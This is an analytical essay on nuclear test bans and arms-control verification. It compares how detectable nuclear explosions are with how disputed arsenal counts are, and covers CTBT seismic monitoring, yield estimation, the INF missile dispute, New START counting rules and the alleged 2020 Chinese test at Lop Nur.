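How much a state would gain from testing depends on the size of its tests. The table condenses a 2002 US National Academies assessment, which the Arms Control Association reproduces. Yields are in tons (t) or kilotons (kt) of TNT. A safety test checks that a warhead would not produce a nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive went off at a single point by accident.

| Size of test | States with less experience could | States with more experience could |
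|---|---|---|
| Subcritical only | Develop simple, bulky fission weapons | Do the same, and gain limited insight into boosted weapons |
| Under 0.1 t | Run safety tests, with difficulty | Run safety tests and validate a simple weapon of about 10 t |
| 0.1 to 10 t | Run safety tests | Validate a simple weapon of about 100 t |
| 10 t to 1–2 kt | Make simple weapons somewhat lighter and more efficient | Partly develop primaries for thermonuclear weapons |
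| 1–2 to 20 kt | Develop low-yield boosted weapons and eventually some primaries | Fully develop some primaries and low-yield thermonuclear weapons |
| Over 20 kt | Eventually develop full thermonuclear weapons | Develop new configurations of them |

The claim that weaker nuclear powers gain most from testing is more convincing for large tests than for tiny ones, because states need long experience to interpret results at very low yields. The Academies concluded in 2012 that very low-yield tests could help Russia somewhat in maintaining its weapons. They made no specific finding for China, which is hard to classify because it has thermonuclear weapons but has conducted only 45 tests. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of the study, tests of one to 100 tons would help all three countries partially validate their design codes and develop low-yield weapons.

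However, the 2012 study found that even experienced states would probably need several multi-kiloton tests before deploying new strategic warheads outside the range of designs they had already tested. The halt therefore preserves the American lead mainly by making it hard for others to prove that radically new warheads work. Russia and China would gain a lot from testing, but they have not openly resumed it. Doing so would hurt them politically, and the United States, which has kept its test site in working order, could resume as well.

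### The case for testing again

American advocates of testing doubt that a lead frozen by the halt remains useful. One concern is that warheads drift from the tested designs, because each life extension replaces parts with new ones that may differ slightly from the originals. Simulation can estimate the combined effect, but nobody has checked the estimate against a full explosion since 1992. Some experts hold that only an explosion can verify that ageing warheads are reliable and safe, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, argued in October 2025 that testing makes nuclear conflict less likely "if you know what you have", Losey (2025) reported in *Experts*.

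In 2009, JASON found no evidence that changes from ageing and life extension had increased the risk to certification of the deployed warheads, according to Lewis's *JASON LEP Study* (2009). JASON added that further life extensions could deal with the problems identified so far. Senior laboratory officials told a visiting researcher in 2013 that stewardship had taught them things about nuclear explosions that testing alone had not, according to *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?* from Stanford's CISAC. These officials have an interest in a programme that funds them, but new tests would also bring the laboratories money and work, and they have still not asked for any.

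The drift argument is weaker for refurbished warheads than for new ones. In 2006 American officials decided that the proposed Reliable Replacement Warhead would not need underground testing, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time. Congress later refused to fund it, so nobody had to act on that judgement. JASON's 2009 review left the certification of some replacement options uncertain. NNSA now aims to demonstrate novel systems within two years and to supply usable weapons within another two. The more such designs differ from tested ones, the less data from old tests can support them. Some analysts already expect new warheads to lead to demands for testing.

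Another argument for testing is that rivals may already be doing it. DiNanno, the State Department official, told senators in March 2026 that Chinese underground tests had yields in the "hundreds of tons" and would leave the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it did not test, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. China denies testing. Schneider (2025) recalls in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* that Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia, had used the same phrase in testimony on the CTBT. Robinson feared that the United States would keep strictly to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. Schneider adds that tests of up to 500 tons would reportedly let designers study the ignition of the boost gas, a critical step in reaching a primary's full yield.

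This is the most serious technical point for testing, because the National Academies' table also shows designers learning about primaries at such yields. Chinese tests at those yields would erode the American lead, but they would not make American warheads unreliable. Copying them would not restore the lead, because China would learn from any further tests of its own. Anderson and Trachtenberg, in *Why the US should resume testing its nuclear arsenal*, reject the claim that an American test would certainly set off a new arms race. They may be right, but Putin has promised to respond in kind.

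The latest certification left the technical position unchanged. Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of US nuclear forces, endorsed it in March 2026. On 13 May Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the laboratory directors and the commander had again certified the stockpile as reliable without explosive testing, TASS reported. He added that a president might have "other reasons" to order a test. Stewardship cannot prevent a test ordered for political reasons, such as putting pressure on China or impressing voters, because simulations don't serve those purposes.

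### Arsenal ceilings had no equivalent

A nuclear test gives a government knowledge, much of which it can also get from simulations and laboratory experiments. Arsenal ceilings limit weapons that the armed forces want for their ability to destroy targets, and only other weapons could replace them.

The INF Treaty allowed such substitutes, since it did not restrict missiles launched from ships and aircraft. The United States, with its large navy and air force, could strike from those platforms, but a truck is cheaper than a ship and easier to hide. The treaty lost support once Washington and, if the American accusation is correct, Moscow wanted the land-based missiles it prohibited.

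New START limited deployed warheads but not stored ones, which served more as insurance than as a substitute for the deployed weapons. In early 2026 the United States had more warheads in storage, as a hedge against technical or political surprises, than it had deployed, according to Topwar.ru's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год*, a Russian version of an estimate by the Federation of American Scientists. This reserve made the treaty's limit easier to accept, but also easier to abandon. Stewardship doesn't make the testing halt easier to abandon, because the laboratories' work makes testing less necessary and an instrumented test would still take years to prepare.

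Arms ceilings have required little sacrifice when governments set them near or above the forces they already planned. The 1972 SALT interim agreement froze American and Soviet missile launchers at roughly the numbers each side had or was building. It left both free to put more warheads on each missile, and both did. The agreement expired in 1977, but both countries went on observing it. The 2002 treaty that preceded New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each, about what both intended to keep. New START required Russia to give up almost nothing at first, because its forces were already below the limits.

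Some ceilings on arsenals did restrict weapons that a government wanted. SALT II, signed in 1979, never entered into force, but the United States kept broadly to its limits until November 1986, when it exceeded one of them by fitting cruise missiles to another bomber. By the time New START expired, American officials wanted the freedom to deploy more warheads, although Russia was still giving up little enough that Putin offered to extend the treaty's limits. To last, a limit evidently has to require little sacrifice from every party whose consent it needs.

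Governments also adjust their plans to treaties, so a force that fits under a ceiling may be that size partly because of the ceiling. Russia in 2011 is a clear exception, because its force had shrunk as Soviet missiles aged out of service faster than it replaced them. The United States plainly wanted the kind of weapon the INF Treaty banned, since it tested one within weeks of leaving.

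## Why a large test is unmistakable and an arsenal count is arguable

Even a limit that is easy to keep can fail if each side comes to believe that the other is cheating. A large nuclear explosion shakes the ground worldwide, and instruments in dozens of countries record it within minutes. A missile in a closed silo gives no such outward sign of how many warheads it carries. To check the number, governments have relied on declarations, inspections and spying, and Washington and Moscow have quarrelled over all three.

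### How the monitoring network works

The CTBT provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, 337 facilities in all. A conference abstract, *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, gives the number of stations of each type.

| Type | Stations | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 (50 primary, 120 auxiliary) | Vibrations in the ground |
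| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 (40 of which also detect radioactive gases) | Radioactive particles in the air |

Underground tests show up mainly on the seismic stations. Eleven stations are enough to monitor the oceans because sound travels thousands of kilometres through deep water with little loss.

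The network is nearly complete. By 30 June 2025, 301 of its 321 stations were in place and 292 were certified (CTBTO, 2025). By February 2026, 307 of its 337 facilities, which include laboratories, were certified (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*).

Local institutions run the stations, which send their readings to a data centre in Vienna. The CTBTO explains that each data stream carries a digital signature and that devices on the equipment enclosures detect tampering. A host government would therefore find it hard to alter the record unnoticed. Within hours of a suspected nuclear explosion, all signatories, including the accused government, receive the same figures for its location, time, magnitude and depth (CTBTO, 2026). Universities and national earthquake services also run thousands of seismometers, many with open data, so anyone who doubts Vienna's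 figures can check them.

Analysts must first rule out an earthquake. An explosion pushes out in every direction, while an earthquake comes from two blocks of rock slipping past each other. Explosions therefore produce strong compression waves but relatively weak shear and surface waves. Depth also helps tell them apart, because many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill.

Seismic waves alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. Radioactive gases can, if they leak out through cracks in the rock, but they are not always detected. After North Korea's first test, in October 2006, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon about two weeks later. The monitoring network found none after the 2009 test, and detection took almost two months after the 2013 test. The gas matters less for a very large blast, since nobody could plausibly bury 100,000 tons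 of chemical explosive without being noticed.

Only larger tests are unmistakable, because the network's reliability depends on the size of the explosion. It detected all six North Korean tests. Floyd puts its threshold at about 500 tonnes, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and told reporters in April 2026 that his organisation was "way less confident" below that, according to Rudaw. The network can detect some smaller explosions, especially near its stations, but it can miss others. India announced two tests of well under a kiloton on 13 May 1998, and no station outside the country is known to have recorded them. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reported that the alleged Chinese test of June 2020, which US officials say was muffled by a large underground cavity, also falls in this range.

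### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from its body-wave magnitude, mb, which measures the waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The standard relation is:

mb = a + b × log10(Y)

Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to explosions of known size. For hard, old rock like that under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the usual values are a = 4.45 and b = 0.75, which Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine published in 1992. For the Nevada test site, John Murphy's 1981 values are a = 3.92 and b = 0.81. Because magnitude depends on the logarithm of yield, multiplying the yield by ten raises the magnitude by only about 0.8.

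The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a one-kiloton blast has magnitude a, which is 4.45 in hard rock and 3.92 in Nevada. The same explosion registers a smaller magnitude in Nevada because the hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the wave. Loose or porous rock around the bomb also weakens the signal.

The US Geological Survey measured North Korea's September 2017 test at magnitude 6.3. Subtracting 4.45 and dividing by 0.75 gives 2.47, and raising ten to that power gives a yield of about 290 kilotons. The CTBTO's magnitude of 6.1 gives about 160 kilotons. The table shows how much the estimate also depends on the constants.

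| Calculation | Hard-rock constants | Nevada constants |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of a 0.5-kiloton blast | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton blast | 4.45 | 3.92 |
| Yield at magnitude 6.1 | 160 kilotons | 490 kilotons |
| Yield at magnitude 6.3 | 290 kilotons | 870 kilotons |

The Nevada figures are not realistic for North Korea, whose test site lies in hard rock, but they show how misleading the wrong constants could be. The magnitudes also need careful measurement. Kim (2019) recalculated them for all six North Korean tests using about 40 stations that had recorded most of the tests. He also simulated the readings of older instruments, because the traditional relations were derived from them.

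Depth adds more uncertainty because rock pressure rises with depth and changes how strongly a blast pushes on its surroundings. Some of the wave also travels upwards, bounces off the surface and follows the direct wave a fraction of a second later, which can strengthen or weaken the peak that seismologists measure. Chaves, Lay and Voytan (2018), in *Yield estimate (230 kt) for a Mueller-Murphy model*, modelled the shape of the waves as well as their size. Assuming a depth of 750 metres and a large zone of damaged rock, they estimated 230 kilotons, plus or minus 50. That margin depends on both assumptions, so the true uncertainty is wider. Voytan, Lay and colleagues (2019) then modelled all six tests and estimated about 250 kilotons for 2017, at the high end of earlier estimates, according to AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* (2019).

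Experts could disagree by 100 kilotons about the yield and still agree that North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. The CTBT bans a 160-kiloton explosion and a 290-kiloton one alike, so the uncertainty does not affect whether a state has broken the rule.

The difference in rock between test sites mattered a great deal under the older treaty that limited tests to 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union and the United States signed it in 1974 and said they would respect the limit long before the treaty entered into force. In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly reported that Soviet tests had probably exceeded it. The largest of those tests had magnitudes a little above 6, which could mean a yield of roughly the legal limit in the rock at Semipalatinsk or several times that in the rock at Nevada. US officials corrected for this difference, but many seismologists thought the correction too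 small and considered the Soviet tests consistent with the limit. In 1988 each side measured a test at the other's site, partly to settle the matter.

That dispute over nuclear explosions resembled later arguments about warheads. Everyone knew the tests had taken place, but a numerical limit made compliance depend on an estimate. The CTBT's advantage therefore comes from its limit of zero as well as from the visibility of explosions.

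### The missile whose range Russia disputed

The INF Treaty's limit was also zero, but it applied only to missiles that could fly at least 500 km, and nobody can tell a missile's range from its exterior. The US government publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) reported. The fullest official account came in late 2018, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. According to Coats, Russia probably began developing the missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s and finished a full series of flight tests by 2015.

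His account depended on an exception in the treaty that let a party test a missile from a fixed launcher on land, at any range, if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Coats said that Russia had first fired the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

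Russia denied any violation and asked for more information, which Coats described as an attempt to find out how the United States had detected the tests. He also said that Russia admitted the missile existed only after the United States published its Russian designation. Russia then maintained that the missile's range was legal.

On 23 January 2019 the Russian defence and foreign ministries displayed the 9M729 missile's launcher and container near Moscow. They said the missile could fly 480 km, 10 km less than the older 9M728, because it carried a heavier warhead with the same engine and fuel. The commander of Russia's missile troops said that every surface-to-surface missile test at the site in question between 2008 and 2014 had stayed below the treaty's limit. The United States and several of its NATO allies did not attend, but the display could not have settled the dispute anyway, because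 nobody can tell from a container how much fuel a missile holds or how far it has flown.

Washington could have challenged the commander's claim by publishing a date, a launch point and a flight path, but it never did. According to The Insider, an investigative news outlet, US statements suggest that the evidence came from satellite images, intercepted signals from the missiles in flight and other intelligence. Publishing it could have shown Russia which signals to encrypt and when to hide a launcher. Keeping it secret protected the means of catching later violations, but the public could not check the US accusation.

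Governments with their own intelligence were better able to judge the American accusation. The Dutch government said in November 2018 that it could confirm the violation independently, and NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the accusation the following month. This makes the accusation more credible, though all of these governments were US allies.

Stronger public evidence came after the treaty had ended. An unnamed military source told Reuters that a 9M729 Russia fired on 5 October 2025 flew more than 1,200 km before hitting a target in Ukraine, according to The War Zone's *Russia's Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025). If so, Russia's claimed maximum range of 480 km is hard to believe. The flight does not prove what Russia tested a decade earlier, because Russia could have modified the missile after 2019, but it fits the American account much better than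 the Russian one.

Russia, in turn, accused the United States of deploying missile-defence launchers in Romania that could also fire banned cruise missiles. Washington replied that those launchers lacked the necessary software and equipment and had never fired one. The two governments disagreed about what counted as a launcher for a banned missile, so better surveillance could not have resolved the dispute.

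### What New START counted

New START gave the two sides more access to each other's forces, but it also required more definitions. It counted the warheads actually mounted on each deployed missile. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

The bomber rule counted each bomber as one warhead. This overstated what was loaded, because American bombers have carried no nuclear weapons in routine service since 1992. It also greatly understated what they could carry in a war. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that about 60 US bombers could draw on as many as 800 weapons in storage. According to *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026), the United States could have deployed about 2,200 strategic warheads without breaking the limit of 1,550.

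New START also counted bombers by their equipment rather than their mission. In the treaty's first data exchange in 2011, the United States had to count 144 bombers, although fewer than half had nuclear missions. The rest still had some nuclear equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*. Removing those bombers from the count could provide nearly half of the reduction the United States needed to reach 700 deployed missiles and bombers, without removing any weapons from its war plans.

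Twice a year, each side declared its total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile or submarine base. Inspectors checked these declarations by sampling. At the start of an inspection, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads themselves. They could check up to ten missiles a year this way, according to the State Department.

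Russia had roughly 470 deployed missiles in 2022. If it had given false figures for a tenth of them, ten random checks would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one false figure. If it had lied about only one missile, the chance would have been about 2%. Inspections were therefore good at deterring large-scale cheating over several years but poor at catching a handful of extra warheads.

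Schneider quotes Christopher Bond, then vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, who said in 2010 that the United States could not "reliably verify" New START's warhead limit. START I had mostly assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, which was easier to check but could be wrong about any particular missile. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, said the new system confirmed declared numbers directly through inspections. Schneider calls the change a mistake, partly because the count became uncertain once inspections stopped.

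### The quarrel over converted launchers

A state could also comply with New START by converting a launcher or bomber so that it could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service noted that the rules for this were much less demanding than those in START I. The looser rules gave both sides flexibility but left more to argue about.

The United States converted 56 launch tubes, four on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, by removing the devices that eject the missiles and bolting the tube covers shut. It also converted 41 B-52H bombers to non-nuclear use. In February 2018, when the limits took effect, Russia complained that it could not confirm that these tubes and bombers were incapable of nuclear use.

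The United States replied that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could check the tubes during inspections for as long as the treaty lasted. The treaty required a procedure whose results the other side could confirm. It had no rule for what should happen if the other side watched a demonstration and remained unconvinced, so each government could cite the text in its favour.

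For March 2021, the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum allowed, while Russia declared 767. The Russian Foreign Ministry objected that the American total depended partly on a "unilateral exclusion" of the converted equipment, TASS reported. Counting the 97 disputed items would have put the United States at 897, over the limit. Russia also wanted to count four silos that the US Air Force used for training, which Washington said could not launch missiles.

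Russia was right that the submarine conversion was reversible, as Congress confirmed when it later provided money to reopen the tubes. The conversion still did not violate the treaty, because the treaty listed removing launch equipment as an acceptable method. The two governments discussed a joint statement on their disagreement but never issued one. Russia could therefore cite the dispute as a grievance when it later explained why it had suspended the treaty.

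### Was Russia over the limit in 2024?

In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. A submarine can carry dozens of warheads, which don't count toward the limit while its missiles are unloaded for long maintenance. Reloading one submarine after this routine work could therefore have put Russia over the limit, unless planners offset the increase elsewhere.

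The State Department's report for 2024 found no large breach but could not exclude a small one. It called this uncertainty a "serious compliance concern" but did not conclude that it threatened American security. Its findings on Russia's refusal to allow inspections and provide data were much firmer, because the United States could observe those refusals directly.

The report acknowledged that inspections and data would have left some uncertainty about the number of Russian warheads. But they would have provided a baseline that satellites and other intelligence could not replace. A year later, the department again found that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* (2026).

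Outsiders drew very different conclusions from the same lack of data. The Federation of American Scientists says Russia may have briefly exceeded the treaty's limit. Schneider thinks Russia probably added warheads in secret to some or all of its forces, and suggests it could have as many as 2,000 more strategic warheads than the federation estimates. The official assessment is better evidence because it draws on secret intelligence, and it contradicts the idea of a large breach before 2025. But it is an estimate, and the public has to take it on trust. Höller (2026) observed in *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says* that both governments have had only their intelligence to go on since the treaty expired.

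### How the disputes affected trust

Eight days after North Korea's 2017 test, the UN Security Council unanimously tightened sanctions. Russia and China disagreed with the United States about much of North Korea policy, but nobody had to persuade them that a test had taken place. North Korea had announced it, seismologists around the world could measure it, and radar satellites showed that the mountain above the site had moved by several metres.

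The United States and Russia argued over the 9M729 missile for more than five years without agreeing on the basic facts. In December 2018 the UN General Assembly rejected a Russian resolution supporting the INF Treaty, by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions. Many states abstained for political reasons, but they also had no independent way to judge which side had broken the treaty.

Secret evidence lets a guilty government keep denying a violation and makes it hard for an innocent one to prove its compliance. Without the inspections it had stopped, Russia could not have proved in 2024 that it had 1,550 warheads or fewer. The United States had the same difficulty with its converted launchers even while inspections continued, because Russia objected to what the inspectors could see. In both cases, critics of the treaty could raise suspicions that supporters could answer only by asking people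 to trust intelligence agencies or lawyers.

Because large tests are easy to detect, a secret one is nearly impossible and a false accusation of one is easy to refute. But detection doesn't stop a government that is willing to break a limit in public. The Soviet Union resumed testing openly in 1961, and North Korea has never hidden its tests.

### A flash at sea, and silos in plain sight

Even an open-air test can be ambiguous. On 22 September 1979 an American satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the air produces such a signal because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball and then becomes transparent. Earlier double flashes recorded by Vela satellites had come from nuclear tests.

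A White House scientific panel concluded in 1980 that the flash a Vela satellite detected in 1979 was probably not a nuclear explosion and that a small meteoroid striking the satellite might have caused it. Many American intelligence officials and weapons scientists disagreed. Some suspected an Israeli test, perhaps with South African help. Later researchers pointed to underwater sound recordings and radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep as evidence of an explosion. No government has admitted responsibility.

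If the flash was an explosion, it was a small one, over an ocean where no state could be held responsible for the site. Only one satellite recorded it, and its two light sensors gave slightly different readings. Today's network would probably provide far more evidence from sound and radioactive particles. Underground tests are also easier to attribute, because they take place on some state's territory. But the panel's conclusion also suited the US government, which would otherwise have faced an awkward choice over punishing Israel. Ambiguous evidence of a test makes it easier for a government to accept a convenient conclusion, as an uncertain arsenal count does.

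Some arsenal limits, however, are easy to check from a distance. Missile silos are large and don't move, and satellites can photograph submarines in port and bombers on runways. The 1972 SALT agreement limited missile launchers largely for this reason, and it barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. In 2021, researchers outside government found new Chinese silo fields in commercial satellite images.

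*The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) proposes using this visibility again. The United States, Russia and China would each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. All three are already below that number, and satellites could count the weapons without inspections. In the last totals that the United States and Russia exchanged, for September 2022, the United States had 659 and Russia had 540.

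China's arsenal is hard to count by satellite. Lewis puts its total at about 492, or about 642 if every missile launcher has a missile in it. The difference is 150 launchers that satellites can see but may not be able to see into. His proposal also limits only missiles and bombers, which satellites can count, so China could put more warheads on each missile without breaking the pledge, and the warheads are what most worries the other side.

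Easy counting also failed to save New START's limits on missiles and bombers. The United States let them expire with the rest of the treaty, even though satellites could check them far better than the warhead limit and both countries were below the cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. U.S. officials' main complaint was that the limits left out China and many Russian weapons.

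## The dispute over very small nuclear tests

The global monitoring network reliably detects only explosions of about 500 tons or more, so a state could break the zero-yield standard with little risk that others would prove it. The United States accuses Russia and China of doing so. Even if the accusations are false, they have given an American president a reason to order tests.

### Where an experiment becomes an explosion

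The symbol k stands for the average number of further splits that each splitting nucleus causes. In a subcritical experiment, k stays below 1. If k rises above 1, the experiment is supercritical, and the number of splits grows exponentially until the heat blows the metal apart. An experiment breaks the zero-yield standard if k exceeds 1, even briefly.

American subcritical experiments have a nuclear yield of roughly 0.1 milligrams of TNT, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach 2026), a study from the German research institute SWP. In a hydronuclear experiment, the chain reaction starts and grows but stops so early that it releases less energy than the chemical explosive around it. Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 hydronuclear experiments during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the largest with a nuclear yield of under half a pound of TNT. President Eisenhower's government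 considered them compatible with its pause in testing, but they would breach the zero-yield standard.

According to a 2012 National Academies study cited in Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026), hydronuclear experiments are useful mainly for safety checks, while tests of 100 tons to one kiloton help designers prove compact weapons. A test meant to have almost no yield can still produce a much larger one. In December 1957, an American safety test called Coulomb-C unexpectedly yielded 500 tons and forced the evacuation of part of the Nevada site.

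Scientists with detectors beside the device can tell whether k passed 1, meaning the reaction was growing, but this isn't visible from outside. A seismometer in another country records only the chemical blast, if it records anything.

### How the negotiators arrived at zero

When the test ban negotiations opened in Geneva in January 1994, the nuclear powers wanted a limit above zero. The United States wanted to keep hydronuclear experiments with yields equivalent to up to four pounds of TNT. Britain wanted a somewhat higher limit, Russia about ten tons and France a few hundred tons. In 1995 some Pentagon officials pressed for a threshold of 500 tons.

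JASON undercut that position in August 1995 by concluding that tests too small to ignite a warhead's boost gas had little value for maintaining American weapons. France was facing worldwide protests over its decision to resume testing in the Pacific, and on 10 August it announced its support for a ban on all nuclear explosions. President Clinton endorsed a zero-yield treaty the next day. Britain followed in September, and Russia had accepted by the spring of 1996. China held out for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions until June 1996, when it settled for a clause that lets a future conference reconsider them.

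The negotiators borrowed their wording from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and, like that treaty, left the word "explosion" undefined. The American delegation had decided early that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble. A list of permitted experiments would have led to arguments over every entry, and writing one would have meant discussing weapon physics with states that had no nuclear weapons.

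Experts still disagree about how much it matters that the test ban treaty does not define a nuclear test. Liang writes that the negotiating parties all understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Rodgers and Bermudez maintain that there is no international agreement on what constitutes a nuclear test. The public record supports Liang on Russia, whose officials told parliament before ratification in 2000 that hydronuclear tests would contradict the treaty. China has published less about its reading. But a government that wanted a looser standard could adopt one without contradicting the treaty text.

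### A false alarm in 1997

The first serious allegation against Russia after the treaty opened for signature turned out to be wrong. On 16 August 1997 seismic stations in northern Europe recorded an event of about magnitude 3.3 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic test site. American intelligence had already noticed activity there, and US officials suspected a nuclear test. The US government asked Russia for an explanation, and the press reported the suspicion within two weeks.

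Because several stations had recorded the event, seismologists could then place it under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site. A smaller shock followed from the same area a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. In November a panel of outside experts convened by the CIA concluded that the event was not nuclear. Its magnitude would correspond to an explosion of about 30 tons in hard rock, well below the level the network is designed to detect reliably. The monitors could settle the case because of the event's location, and a weak signal from directly beneath a test site would have been harder to dismiss.

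### The claims about Russia since 2019

In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the zero-yield standard. When journalists pressed him, he spoke of Russia's capability to conduct tests that would violate it. Two weeks later his agency stated that Russia had conducted tests that produced nuclear yield. Russia called the charge a fabrication. The State Department has repeated its concerns in its annual compliance reports, but it has at times conceded that it did not know how many yield-producing tests, if any, Russia had conducted in a given year.

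The US government has never published a date, place or yield for any alleged Russian test. The accusation may rest on good secret intelligence, but outsiders have even less to examine than they had with the 9M729 missile, whose name and test method Washington eventually disclosed. The activity at Novaya Zemlya also has a plausible innocent explanation, since Russia openly says it conducts subcritical experiments there.

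The State Department's August 2019 report said that China had probably carried out several weapon-related "tests or experiments" in 2018 but did not conclude that China had violated the treaty.

### The signal of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, one of them on 22 June 2020, and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory. China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

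Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw gave the time as 9:18 GMT and the magnitude as 2.75. A station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from the Lop Nur test site, had recorded the signal. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion" (Brumfiel, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, NPR, 2026). He would not say how large the explosion was or whether Washington had evidence beyond the seismic data.

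Floyd's position changed slightly as details emerged. On 6 February he said that the CTBTO's network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the date in question. On 17 February he confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, far below the size it can reliably identify. The statements are compatible, because stations can record a tremor that analysts cannot classify. But the first gave the impression that there was nothing to discuss.

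NORSAR, the Norwegian foundation that monitors seismic signals for nuclear tests, found the 9:18 signal independently. The compression waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which suggests an explosion. But small earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's verification work, told NPR that the event could still have been natural. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

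Satellite images have added little evidence for or against the charge. Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change, but China could have used another part of the site or finished digging before March. Rodgers and Bermudez also searched geological databases for the day of the Makanchi signal and found no seismic event at the site, only a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 km away, more than an hour after the signal. Other satellite pictures show that China built roads, power lines, explosives stores and tunnels at Lop Nur between 2020 and 2024. A state preparing subcritical experiments would need much the same things, and there has been similar construction in Nevada and at Novaya Zemlya.

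### From magnitude 2.75 to a yield

The American case depends on decoupling, which means muffling a test by setting it off in a large cavity. An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks its surroundings, and much of that force travels outwards as seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the gas spreads out first and pushes on the walls more gently, so the rock springs back and the waves are weaker. As a rule of thumb, fully muffling a one-kiloton test deep underground takes a cavity about 25 metres in radius, and the radius grows with the cube root of the yield. A 200-ton test would need a cavity about 15 metres in radius, and miners would have to remove some 14,000 cubic metres of rock without attracting attention.

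The United States tried decoupling in 1966 with the Sterling test, a 380-ton explosion inside the cavity that an earlier, larger test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The best recorded result for a salt dome is a 70-fold reduction in apparent yield. The National Academies expected a factor of 20 to 40 in other rock. These lower factors are more realistic for Lop Nur because, according to Liang, China carried out its underground tests there in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, however, consider the site well suited to decoupling because of its salt lake.

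The yield calculation uses the same relation between magnitude and yield as the earlier one for North Korea. With the hard-rock constants, subtracting 4.45 from the magnitude of 2.75 gives −1.70, and dividing by 0.75 gives −2.27. Ten to that power is 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tons. Multiplying by 20 and by 40 gives a true yield of roughly 110 to 220 tons.

Researchers fitted those constants mostly to explosions of a kiloton or more, so they may be unreliable for explosions of a few tons. In theory, the magnitude of very small explosions should fall faster as the yield shrinks, with b closer to 1. The table compares the results in tons of TNT.

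| Assumption about the cavity | Hard rock, b = 0.75 | Hard rock, b = 1 | Nevada constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cavity | 5 | 20 | 36 |
| Reduction by a factor of 20 | 110 | 400 | 720 |
| Reduction by a factor of 40 | 220 | 800 | 1,400 |
| Reduction by a factor of 70 (salt only) | 380 | 1,400 | 2,500 |

Lop Nur's rock makes the Nevada column unlikely to apply, but the first two columns range from 5 to 800 tons, even without counting salt. Published estimates span a similar range. Rombach reports a State Department figure of 10 tons without a cavity, which becomes 200 to 400 tons with one. Dando suggested tens of tons without a cavity, and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with one.

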